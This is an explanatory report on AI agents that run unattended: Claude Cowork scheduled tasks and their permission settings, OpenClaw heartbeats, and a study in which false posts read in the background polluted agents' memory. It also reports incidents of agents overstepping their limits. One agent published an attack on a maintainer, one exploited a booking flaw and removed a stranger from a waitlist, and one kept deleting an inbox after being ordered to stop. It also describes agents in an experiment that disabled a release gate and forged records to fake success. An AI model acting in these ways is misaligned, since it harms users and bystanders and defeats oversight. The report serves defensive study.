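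Skip is hard to reconcile with unattended use. According to *Using Cowork Safely*, the earlier guidance reserved this mode, then called "Act without asking", for people who were actively supervising and could stop Claude immediately, which a sleeping user cannot do. Anthropic now tells users to choose Skip only when they completely trust every action, connector and file involved. Nobody can completely trust an inbox that accepts mail from strangers, so a careful reader would still rule out Skip for the morning digest. Anthropic is gradually merging Cowork with ordinary chat, and the combined version's permission menu offers only Auto and Manual.

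Each scheduled task has its own approval mode, which users choose when they create a task through the set-up form. If they create one in conversation, they review the name, schedule and instructions that Claude proposes, but Anthropic doesn't mention the approval mode as part of that review. They can check and change it afterwards, but might not think to.

### When a task meets "Always ask"

"Always ask" is the only setting that makes Claude seek approval in all three modes, so it suits a tool that sends email. If a scheduled task needs that tool, the run may wait for the user or finish without using the tool. Both outcomes are safer than sending the supplier the wrong reply, but Anthropic doesn't specify what determines which one happens.

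Cowork can send a question to the user's phone, so a user who is away from their computer can still read a draft and approve it. They might also approve it without reading it properly, for instance if they have just woken up.

The user can let a task continue without asking by setting its mode to Manual and choosing "Allow for all scheduled runs" when Claude asks to use a tool. This standing permission covers only that task, while "Always allow" covers the tool everywhere. For example, the user can let the digest post to a team's Slack channel without letting every other task and conversation post there.

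"Always ask" has two weaknesses. It covers only the chosen tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another one. Also, if the user taps "Always allow" for that tool in any chat, even on a phone, that choice replaces "Always ask", and the next scheduled run could use the tool without pausing.

### Advice the product could enforce

Users can't monitor scheduled tasks in real time, so Anthropic tells them to start with summaries and review every run. It also tells them not to schedule messages, purchases or other actions that are hard to undo, to keep sensitive files out of scheduled tasks, and to pause tasks they no longer need.

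The advice is sound, and Anthropic's examples mostly follow it. In the July launch post, Claude prepares a client briefing at 6 a.m. and leaves the follow-up email as a draft. The rule on sensitive data is harder to follow, because the briefing draws on email threads and call transcripts, which many clients would consider confidential.

Reviewing every run is realistic for a weekly report but tiring for an hourly task, which produces 24 sessions a day. In Anthropic's *Best practices for getting started with Claude Cowork*, a marketing manager at the company recommends recurring tasks whose output a user can judge in 15 seconds. At that speed, 24 reviews would take six minutes a day. A 15-second check can show whether a summary looks right, but not whether Claude leaked something in a web search while preparing it. To catch a leak, the user would have to open the session and read the steps.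 Any review also comes after the task has acted, as *Using Cowork Safely* points out.

Scheduled tasks otherwise have the same capabilities as ordinary Cowork tasks. Nothing in Anthropic's help pages suggests that Cowork refuses to schedule a task that sends messages or buys things. The user has to apply the advice by adjusting the settings for each tool.

Anthropic enforces one limit itself, whether or not users read the safety guide. Scheduled tasks can't use accounts linked through Personal Finance, a feature it introduced in November 2026 that lets Americans connect their bank, loan and investment accounts to Claude. ChatGPT, by contrast, lets its timed tasks use ChatGPT Finances. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the limit. The limit covers only the linked accounts, so a scheduled task with access to the user's inbox could still read a statement emailed by the bank.

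An organisation's administrators can turn off lasting "Always allow" permissions, so Claude needs fresh approval each time it uses a tool that requires permission. They can also decide whether members may run sessions without approval prompts.

Anthropic could therefore do more for individual users with its existing permission settings. It could set every tool that sends, buys or shares to "Always ask" in new scheduled tasks, and let users lift this with "Allow for all scheduled runs". The user would make one extra decision per tool, while they are present and thinking about that task.

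Such a default would leave more tasks stalled or incomplete. A frustrated user might then choose "Always allow" instead, which gives broader permission and bypasses the review in Auto mode. The design would need to make the narrow permission easier to choose.

### Who answers for a scheduled task

Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including "actions taken by scheduled tasks". Anthropic doesn't explain how this would apply if a stranger's email caused a loss.

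There are good reasons to put responsibility on the user. The user writes the instruction, connects the apps and sets the time. They also know things that Anthropic can't, such as whether a supplier would treat a casual reply as a binding order. A ban on sending messages would stop people from scheduling harmless ones, like a weekly status update to their own team. Mistral, a French AI company, takes a similar approach. Its guide *Schedule tasks* recommends read-only prompts for unattended runs, then tells users to choose "Always allow" for any sensitive action that must go ahead without them. Anthropic's permission for a single task is more careful.

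These reasons are strongest when the instruction is at fault. For example, someone who schedules a task to answer every customer complaint and never reads the answers has taken a risk they could have understood.

They work less well for prompt injection. The harm in that case comes from an attacker and from Claude's failure to resist, and the user may only have received an email. Anthropic trains the model, designs the safety review and chooses the default settings. It also receives reports of attacks from many users, while each user sees only their own account. In January, Willison objected to related guidance that told Cowork users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. He didn't think it was fair to ask this of people who aren't programmers, according to VentureBeat. Even an expert can't watch for these actions when a scheduled task runs unattended, so the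 user's only reliable precaution is to limit what the task may do.

The October move weakens the case further, because Anthropic changed when existing tasks could run and individual subscribers could decline only by pausing or deleting the tasks. It is reasonable to hold people responsible for the schedule they chose, but less so for a change the company made to it later.

### When the cautions appeared

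When Anthropic launched Cowork in January, it warned that the agent could take "potentially destructive actions" and suggested limiting Claude to a single folder and keeping separate backups, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about Anthropic Claude Cowork*.

The February release note for scheduled tasks has no such warning. It describes the feature and links to the help page on scheduling. The current version of that page explains how to create and manage tasks, but the advice about messages, purchases and sensitive files is only in the separate safety guide. A user could follow the link and set up a task without seeing that advice. Press coverage only partly made up for this. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* added its own reminder to be careful about what the software can access.

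Anthropic probably added the cautions about scheduled tasks to its safety guide within about six weeks of launching the feature, and may have done so on launch day. An archived copy of the guide, *Using Cowork safely*, from 10 February, two weeks before the launch, does not mention scheduled tasks in its advice or its list of users' responsibilities. Fastio's *How to Use Claude Cowork Safely*, an undated guide from a company that sells workspaces for AI agents, includes both the advice and the point about responsibility. It describes Cowork as a research preview, a stage that ended on 9 April, so it was probably written before then.

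They have since reached some users by other routes. Dartmouth College, for instance, tells its staff and students in its *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* to be "extra cautious with scheduled tasks".

Anthropic had a good opportunity to repeat the advice when it announced cloud runs in July, because tasks no longer needed an open laptop. Instead it reassured readers that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." That is true of the drafted email in its example but too strong as a general promise, because a user who has set the sending tool to "Always allow" won't see an approval prompt in any of the three modes.

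### What the system cards test

Anthropic made both of the main changes to scheduling shortly after a model release, though neither change needed a new model. Scheduled tasks came eight days after Claude Sonnet 4.6, and cloud runs came a week after Claude Sonnet 5.

The card summaries for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and for Claude Opus 5, released in late July, list the same areas of agent safety: malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, automated influence operations, and resistance to prompt injection. Neither list includes scheduled runs or unanswered approval prompts. The full cards may still contain a relevant result, since a summary can leave out individual tests.

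The prompt injection results are still useful because scheduled tasks encounter the same kinds of hostile text as attended ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. An attacker could make 15 attempts against an hourly task in less than a day.

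Opus 5 did better still against attacks through the browser, none of which succeeded. But The Decoder notes that in products such as Cowork, this holds only with Auto mode on. Auto mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. A scheduled task in Skip mode has no check on its actions, so the result doesn't apply to it. Some attacks may also succeed against an Auto-mode task if the user has set its connectors to "Always allow", since Claude doesn't review most of what it does with them.

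## OpenClaw's heartbeat: an experiment on background reading

Claude Cowork's Auto mode scans incoming material for hidden instructions, but a text can mislead an assistant without containing instructions. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether false claims that an agent reads in the background later appear in its answers to the user. They used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that spread quickly in early 2026.

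People run OpenClaw on their own computers and talk to it through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can edit files, run commands and use online services, and it keeps notes from one conversation to the next. Users choose which model it uses. Within weeks of its release, other developers had built variants, including PicoClaw for low-powered devices and NanoClaw, which runs the agent in an isolated container.

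### How a heartbeat works

Each heartbeat goes through four steps, according to the current documentation, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*:

1. **Timer.** A scheduler starts a run every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some ways of signing in to Anthropic's models. It does so all night unless the user sets active hours.
2. **Instructions.** OpenClaw sends the model a standing prompt and adds the user's checklist, if there is one. The sample checklist includes a quick scan of inboxes for anything urgent.
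3. **Agent turn.** The model receives the prompt as if it were a message from the user, with the same tools it has in an ordinary chat. By default it has up to ten minutes to open emails, browse or run commands.
4. **Reply.** If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed phrase, which OpenClaw recognises and hides. Otherwise, OpenClaw delivers the reply as an alert.

At the default interval, the heartbeat runs 48 times a day. Most runs should add nothing to the chat, since few people want a message every half hour.

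OpenClaw has narrowed what the agent does on its own initiative. It used to prompt the model to consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check up on "your human" during the day, according to the 7 January version of its documentation, *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026). It now prompts the model to follow a checklist and not to infer old tasks from earlier chats. The checklist used to be a file called HEARTBEAT.md and is now in a database.

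The model can rewrite this checklist during a heartbeat. This is convenient when a task is finished, but a prompt injection in an email could also get the model to rewrite the checklist, changing what every later heartbeat does.

### Why the shared session matters

A session is the running record of messages and tool results that OpenClaw sends to the model with each request. By default, heartbeats run in the same session as the user's chat, so if the user has mentioned waiting for a contract, the agent can recognise it when it arrives at 3 a.m.

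What the agent reads during a heartbeat can also affect what it later does for the user. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an email that seems to come from a coworker and recommends a particular version of some software. The agent reads the email during a heartbeat, and the user never opens it. Several days later, the user asks the agent to install the software, and it chooses that version.

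If the user had asked the agent to look up the best version, the answer would probably have come with a source to check. After a heartbeat, the claim can look like something the agent already knew. The chat window hides the heartbeat's prompt and tool calls, so the user may not realise the agent has read anything.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as a path from exposure to memory to behaviour. The agent reads a false claim, the claim stays in the session or goes into the agent's notes, and the agent relies on it in a later answer. A claim in the session normally disappears when the session resets, but one in the notes can last much longer because OpenClaw loads its main notes file at the start of each new session.

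The attacker gives the agent no orders and needs no access to it. A filter for prompt injection therefore has little to detect.

### A copy of a social network for agents

Heartbeats may read email, Slack channels, news feeds or calendar invitations. Zhang and colleagues chose a social network for their test, because one post there can reach many agents even if the attacker doesn't know who owns them. Moltbook, a site like Reddit whose members are mostly AI agents, claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in January 2026. False posts there would have reached other people's agents, so the researchers built a closed copy called MissClaw.

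They set up five OpenClaw agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The agents had the same tools and settings but different personas, which are written descriptions of character that OpenClaw users can edit. The researchers then wrote nine scenarios in three domains:

- In software security, posts recommended a version of a real package that has a known flaw.
- In finance, posts favoured the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services.
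- In academic references, posts praised a paper that does not exist.

After a heartbeat in which the agent read the posts, the researchers asked it a related question, such as which version a team should install. They counted an answer as misled if it adopted the false claim without pointing out the problem.

### Answers in the same session

In the first experiment, the question followed immediately, in the same session. The researchers varied whether the post came from a moderator or an ordinary account, and whether all the comments agreed with it.

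Agreement among commenters had a larger effect than the poster's status. When at least one commenter expressed doubt, the agents adopted the claim much less often, even if a moderator had written the post. Posts from ordinary accounts still misled many agents if every comment supported them. This makes the attack easy to carry out, since an attacker may be unable to become a moderator but can usually create several accounts that agree with one another.

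With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the results depended heavily on persona:

| Persona | Character | Misled answers | Misled answers with web search available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | Takes risks, dismisses warnings | 61% | 61% |
| Cheerful | Optimistic, avoids conflict | 58% | 53% |
| Curious | Asks many questions | 50% | 50% |
| Wise | Measured, considers several views | 50% | 47% |
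| Skeptical | Asks for sources | 17% | 11% |

The "up to 61%" figure in the study's summary comes from the Bold persona. The average across all five personas was 47% without web search and 44% with it. Configuring an agent to be agreeable may also make it easier to mislead, and a few sentences asking it to demand evidence could help more than a search tool.

Web search helped little, partly because the agents could choose not to use it. In the financial scenarios, the Bold agent did worse with search available (92%) than without it (67%). These percentages are consistent with 12 answers in each condition, so the difference is three answers and could easily be chance.

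### From the session into the agent's notes

The second experiment tested whether a false claim could outlast the session. After the heartbeat, the agents did some ordinary tasks, and the researchers asked them to save what they had learned. The least explicit request was a casual hint to jot down anything interesting, and the most explicit told the agents to review the session and save useful findings in the notes file. None mentioned the false claim. The researchers then started a new session and asked the related question.

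The third experiment was more realistic. The agent browsed a community with 20 posts, only one of them misleading, while new harmless posts kept arriving. OpenClaw also trimmed old material from the session, as it does by default.

Both experiments used a moderator's post with unanimous comments. These are the results without web search:

| Request to save | Saved the claim, single post | Misled later, single post | Saved the claim, 1 post in 20 | Misled later, 1 post in 20 |
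|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit instruction to review and save | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The row of zeros works as a control. The agents did not favour the bad options on their own, and claims that were not saved in the notes did not carry over to the next session. An agent could still retain a false claim even if its user never asks it to save anything, because OpenClaw can also save notes automatically when it is about to shorten a long session. The experiment was too brief to show much about how often this would happen over months of use.

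Web search gave more protection in a new session than in the old one. It reduced the highest rate from 76% to 42% with a single post, and from 18% to 11% with diluted posts. But the single post still misled the assistant in 60% of software answers after the explicit instruction, even though public security advisories contained the right answer.

Dilution reduced the effect by much more. For someone whose agent browses a busy feed, 18% is a better guide than 76%, but even the 18% rate came from an unusually thorough request to save. Ordinary requests led to rates between 4% and 11%.

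These smaller figures are also imprecise. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row, one for each persona in each scenario, so 18% would be eight runs. If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 9% to 31%. The agents saved the diluted claim in two fewer runs after a direct instruction than after a polite request, but that difference is probably due to chance.

However, each agent was exposed only once. An agent with a heartbeat may check the same feed 48 times a day and see the same claim repeatedly, in different words and from different accounts. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the effect of repetition, and their false posts didn't adapt to the agent's behaviour as a determined attacker's might.

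### What the experiment leaves open

All five agents ran on the same small model. A stronger model might question the posts more often, but it might also be better at finding and saving what seems important in a long session, so it isn't obvious whether the posts would influence it more or less. The researchers tested the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, which is now many updates old.

Claude Haiku 4.5 also graded the answers. Using a model to grade model-written answers is a weakness in many studies, but it probably matters less here because most scenarios only required checking whether an answer named a certain version or cited a certain paper, and the researchers verified a sample by hand.

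The experiment has no condition in which a user asked the agent to read the same posts and followed along. The posts might have misled Claude Haiku 4.5 just as often with a user watching. So the study shows that background reading can distort later answers, but not that it does so more than reading a user follows. Experiments that vary how closely people follow an agent address that question more directly.

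There is still reason to expect a difference, because a user who watched the agent open a post about an investment could discount its recommendation or ask it to forget the post, which they couldn't do if they didn't know the agent had read it. But they would have to notice the post and recognise it as doubtful, which would be difficult with the fake papers.

### The fix and the untested defences

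Zhang and colleagues suggest four defences but tested none of them: recording the source of each saved note, making heartbeat activity easier to see, running heartbeats in a separate session, and checking background information more strictly before using it in sensitive tasks.

In the experiment, an unsaved claim had no effect once the session changed, which offers some indirect support for running heartbeats in separate sessions. OpenClaw now has an option to do this, but it is off by default, and the documentation recommends it mainly to save money. A heartbeat that includes the whole conversation can use about 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process), while an isolated one uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens compared with at most 240,000.

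With isolation, the agent no longer knows about the contract the user mentioned. The protection is also incomplete if the agent can still edit its notes, because it could save a false claim during the heartbeat.

OpenClaw changed how it records heartbeats soon after the version that the researchers tested. A fix that its developers proposed in February, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, deletes a heartbeat from the session record if the agent had nothing to report. The developers wanted to stop empty exchanges from filling the session, and their description doesn't mention security. The fix should still improve security, because a misleading post that the agent read but didn't report would no longer be in the record when the user asked the agent to save the session.

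The fix doesn't apply to heartbeats that produce an alert. Deleting the record also makes it harder to find out later what the agent read. According to OpenClaw, the stored transcript can still contain hidden heartbeats for auditing, so the deletion may not cover every case now.

In newer versions, if a heartbeat finds something meaningful but doesn't trigger an alert, OpenClaw also deliberately saves the result and gives it to the model with the user's next message. This makes the agent better informed, but it recreates part of the path from background activity to chat that Zhang and colleagues warned about. They haven't published results for these versions.

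### What carries over to commercial assistants

The percentages don't carry over to other assistants because they depend on the model, the personas and how OpenClaw handles sessions. But the same path could exist in any assistant that reads outsiders' material with no user present, retains information from it and later uses that information without showing where it came from.

Claude Cowork nearly fits this description. Its fresh cloud sessions should block the same-session route, but its memory carries over between tasks. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can draw on earlier runs, so a false report the assistant accepts on Monday could affect what it counts as news on Tuesday. Neither possibility is evidence that these products fail as often as the OpenClaw agents did.

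A company could easily test this by planting a false claim in a mailbox, letting a scheduled task read it, and asking a related question in a new chat a few days later. Scores for resisting prompt injection can't replace this test, because an assistant can refuse every planted command and still treat a false claim as true.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

The reported harm from personal agents has so far been more direct than a bad recommendation. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him.

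Shambaugh investigated the agent in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent's public record showed 59 hours of continuous activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and it published the 1,100-word attack eight hours in. A person working alone could hardly have stayed active that long, although someone could have sent the agent instructions during that time.

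The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and The Shamblog published their statement. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to find projects, submit code and answer comments. These reminders were scheduled tasks in the sense used here, and the operator didn't mention the heartbeat in the statement. The operator said they supervised the agent with replies of five to ten words and had not reviewed the post before it appeared.

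The agent sometimes reported comments to the operator, who usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". This gave it broad standing permission. The operator had also told it to blog about its work so that they could follow along without getting messages, so they mainly checked on the agent by reading posts that were already public.

By this account, nobody was watching when the agent published the attack, but the operator could have stopped it at any time. When they learned of the negative reaction, they told the agent to "act more professional", and they left it running for six days after the post. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but did not protect Shambaugh from the attack.

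The statement is hard to verify. It comes from an anonymous person with a reason to play down their role, who wrote in one garbled line that they "did tell it what to say", probably leaving out a "not". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

The agent's persona file may have contributed. It contained instructions not to "stand down" and to push back against people, along with permission for the agent to edit the file. The operator didn't know when some of these lines had appeared, and said that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Background reading could have shaped the agent's character, as it shaped answers in the experiment, but no published log shows that it did.

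Shambaugh could reject the agent's code but could not shut the agent down. He asked its operator to do so, and the agent's GitHub account then went inactive.

Another agent harmed a stranger in August 2026. An Australian named Andrew asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him a gym class. Sharma (2026) reported in *AI agent hacks gym booking system* that the agent found a flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed, and that it removed another person from a waitlist without being asked. Sharma's report, which relies on one by the Australian broadcaster ABC, is good evidence that an agent can exceed a simple request, but weaker evidence about how closely Andrew was following the run.

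### The inbox deletion its owner watched

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was following OpenClaw's run on her phone when it deleted her inbox, although the incident is often cited as a warning about autonomous agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, OpenClaw was already archiving old email from some of her other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began deleting email anyway.

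Willison (2026) reproduced her account and described her screenshots. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she ordered it to stop three times, more bluntly each time, while it kept running commands to clear out old messages. She then ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes there.

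OpenClaw deleted hundreds of the director's emails, according to the machine-written summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). One command in the screenshots refers to moving messages to the trash, so she may have been able to recover some of them.

Yue blamed compaction, in which OpenClaw replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. The same instruction had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she believes the summary left out her order to wait. This is her own diagnosis, but it fits what happened. If she is right, the test gave her false confidence because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

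Watching the agent limited the damage. One of its commands was to keep looping until it had cleared everything old, and it might have finished if Yue had been asleep. But watching didn't let her prevent the first deletions, and she couldn't stop the later ones from her phone. A stop order typed into a chat works only if the software delivers it in time and the model follows it. Killing the process requires neither, but the user has to be able to reach the computer.

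Her instruction to wait was also only text in the session. If the agent had had read-only access to the inbox, it could not have changed her email even after losing that instruction.

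## Does it matter whether anyone is watching?

Either side of the argument over unattended runs can cite what happened to Summer Yue's inbox, because her presence limited the damage and read-only access would have prevented it.

### Presence or permissions

The first argument for having a user present is that permissions can't always separate a correct action from a mistaken one. A user who lets an assistant send email has allowed both the correct reply to a supplier and one with the wrong delivery date. Both messages use the same tool and go to the same address, so no setting separates them, but a person who knows the date can spot the error. That person can also stop a run early, and may notice odd behaviour that nobody thought to forbid. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* makes part of this argument, warning that agents working with less human oversight have more room to misread what users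 want.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Even agents that recognised the manipulation tended to prioritise finishing the task. A human overseer helped them avoid the manipulation, but overseeing them took attention and effort.

The case for permissions is that if people approve almost everything when they are present, their presence changes few outcomes, and the harm depends on what the assistant can do. On this view, makers should put their effort into limits and automatic checks, which work whether or not a user is present.

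Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often a user who is present catches a harmful action that the permissions allow. Most of the evidence comes from programming agents. Their users are probably better than average at judging what an agent is doing, so the results may overstate how well people in general oversee agents.

### How users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

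Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these interruptions probably saved time without preventing any harm, but a user who is asleep can't make any of them.

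Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and requested approval in 11%, but nobody can answer during an unattended run.

Anthropic used these findings to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It thinks regulators should ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This argument weakens the case for approval prompts but not for having a user present, since a sleeping user can't intervene.

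The same research suggests that developers mostly leave agents alone with low-risk work. Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million tool calls, largely from other companies' software, for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Routine system checks during heartbeats scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Watching email and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. Only 0.8% of all calls seemed irreversible, though one irreversible mistake can outweigh many harmless checks. Claude made these estimates from single calls, without seeing the whole system.

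By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Users look harder at plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude proposes for approval.

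Most of the commands were probably safe, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that people are careless. Dismissed prescription warnings are similarly hard to interpret. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of doctors and other clinicians who dismissed automatic warnings about prescriptions. The average share of warnings dismissed ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. Experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the dismissals they checked appropriate, depending on the study. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they ought to refuse.

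### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic arranged such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user.

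The testers refused 143 of the commands and the automatic reviewer blocked 937. The reviewer caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had let through. From these figures it is possible to work out what a combination of the two would have stopped:

| Who checks the command | Stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% |
| The tester alone | 143 | 13.6% |
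| The automatic reviewer alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Both, if either can refuse | 943 | 89.6% |

Without automatic review, testers stopped about one dangerous command in seven. With it, they stopped about one more in every 175. Testers also refused fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work. None of the testers' own files were at risk, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. A programmer about to delete a company's database has more reason to read the prompt. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easy for a model to recognise. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study while making auto mode the default. But these biases would have to be very large to explain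 the gap between 13.6% and 89%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode. If people prefer manual approval for risky work on live systems, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if the approval prompts helped prevent it.

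### Why people miss things while watching

Psychologists studied this problem in aircraft and control rooms long before language models existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of *automation complacency*, in which people who supervise an automated system monitor it too little and miss its failures. But people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was.

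Few people use an AI assistant under those conditions, because they hand over work so they can do something else. Long runs also make it harder to pay attention. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on people who supervise automation, cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Better assistants may not solve this. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* states that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices.

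Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found much the same with a coding agent. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that the supplied tests exposed, and in two it had a fault that the tests missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

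Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in Python helped, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure made people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came directly after one whose tests had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If alertness fades that quickly, a user who has received a good digest every morning for a month is unlikely to read the next one with much suspicion.

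### An experiment with silent, trusting and questioning users

The studies so far measure what people catch. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, examined whether a user's behaviour also changes what the agent does. They gave agents three office-style jobs in isolated computer environments, each impossible to finish without breaking a written rule:

- **Retention.** The agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit. Even after it removed everything it was free to delete, it could reach the limit only by deleting records under a legal hold.
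- **Release.** The agent had to put a new version of some software into service, but the release manager hadn't issued the required approval.
- **Sharing.** The agent had to send a partner a customer list that included people whose details the privacy policy didn't allow it to share.

In every case the agent could stop, leave the protected material alone and report the problem. Lee and colleagues counted a violation if the agent broke the rule or faked the result. They checked the final files automatically, without using a model as a judge.

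The study tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download, and one commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model completed 288 episodes, covering three tasks with four starting variations each, all run four times under each of six conditions. Two conditions had no user. In one, the agent ran with its standard software. In the other, the software added an instruction not to leave the task unfinished, and repeated it up to six times if the agent tried to stop early.

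The other four conditions kept that push and added a scripted user, who replied whenever the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop.

| Condition | What the scripted user contributed | Violations, three open-weight models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, standard software | Nothing | 38.9% | 0% |
| Alone, pushed to finish | Nothing | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Silent user | A notice that the user had not responded | 47.2% | 16.7% |
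| Assenting user | A brief go-ahead | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Trusting user | An expression of trust and a request to keep going | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Questioning user | A question about whether the agent was confident in its last action, and why | 41.7% | 2.1% |

The push to finish raised violations in all four models. Many violations were deliberate workarounds. In the release task, some agents switched off a safety gate that, according to its file, only the release manager could change. In the retention task, one agent deleted protected records and then added rows with invented details to the index so the records seemed to be there.

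Developers add this kind of push because it helps with ordinary work. On a separate set of difficult optimisation problems, it raised the share of attempts that produced a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. It is also tempting to use in scheduled tasks, because if a run stops early overnight, the user has nothing in the morning.

For the open-weight models, a trusting user did not significantly reduce violations compared with no user. A questioning user, who asked for reasons, brought violations back almost to the level without the push, and did not reduce performance on the optimisation problems. Lee and colleagues group the silent, assenting and trusting users together as "quiet" oversight, with a violation rate of 53.7%. The experiment supports their broad conclusion that safety depends on the user as well as the model.

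Results varied within the groups, though. Models committed far fewer violations with the silent and assenting users than with the trusting one, and only eight more with the silent user than with the questioning user in 144 episodes, which could be chance. The benefit of questioning also depended on the task. In the retention task, the open-weight models broke the rule in 66.7% of episodes with a trusting user and 20.8% with a questioning one. In the sharing task, the rate was 33.3% with both. GPT-5.6 Luna had three violations in 48 episodes with the trusting user and one with the questioning user, too few to show whether the type of user mattered.

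With the silent user, violations fell by about 22 percentage points compared with leaving the pushed agent alone, even though this "user" did nothing. The conditions with a user also added pauses and an approval gate, which held the agent's first change to a file or database for sign-off. The gate never blocked a violation, but stopping at it may have given the agent a chance to reconsider, in which case the interruption accounts for part of the benefit.

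No human watched the agent in any of the six conditions. The questioning user was a script that asked for reasons and then approved whatever the agent answered. Since the script couldn't judge the answer, the protection must have come from the agent having to explain its last action. A real user who read the answer and refused permission might protect more, but an assistant's software could ask the same question during an unattended run. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether agents respond as well to a question they know comes from software.

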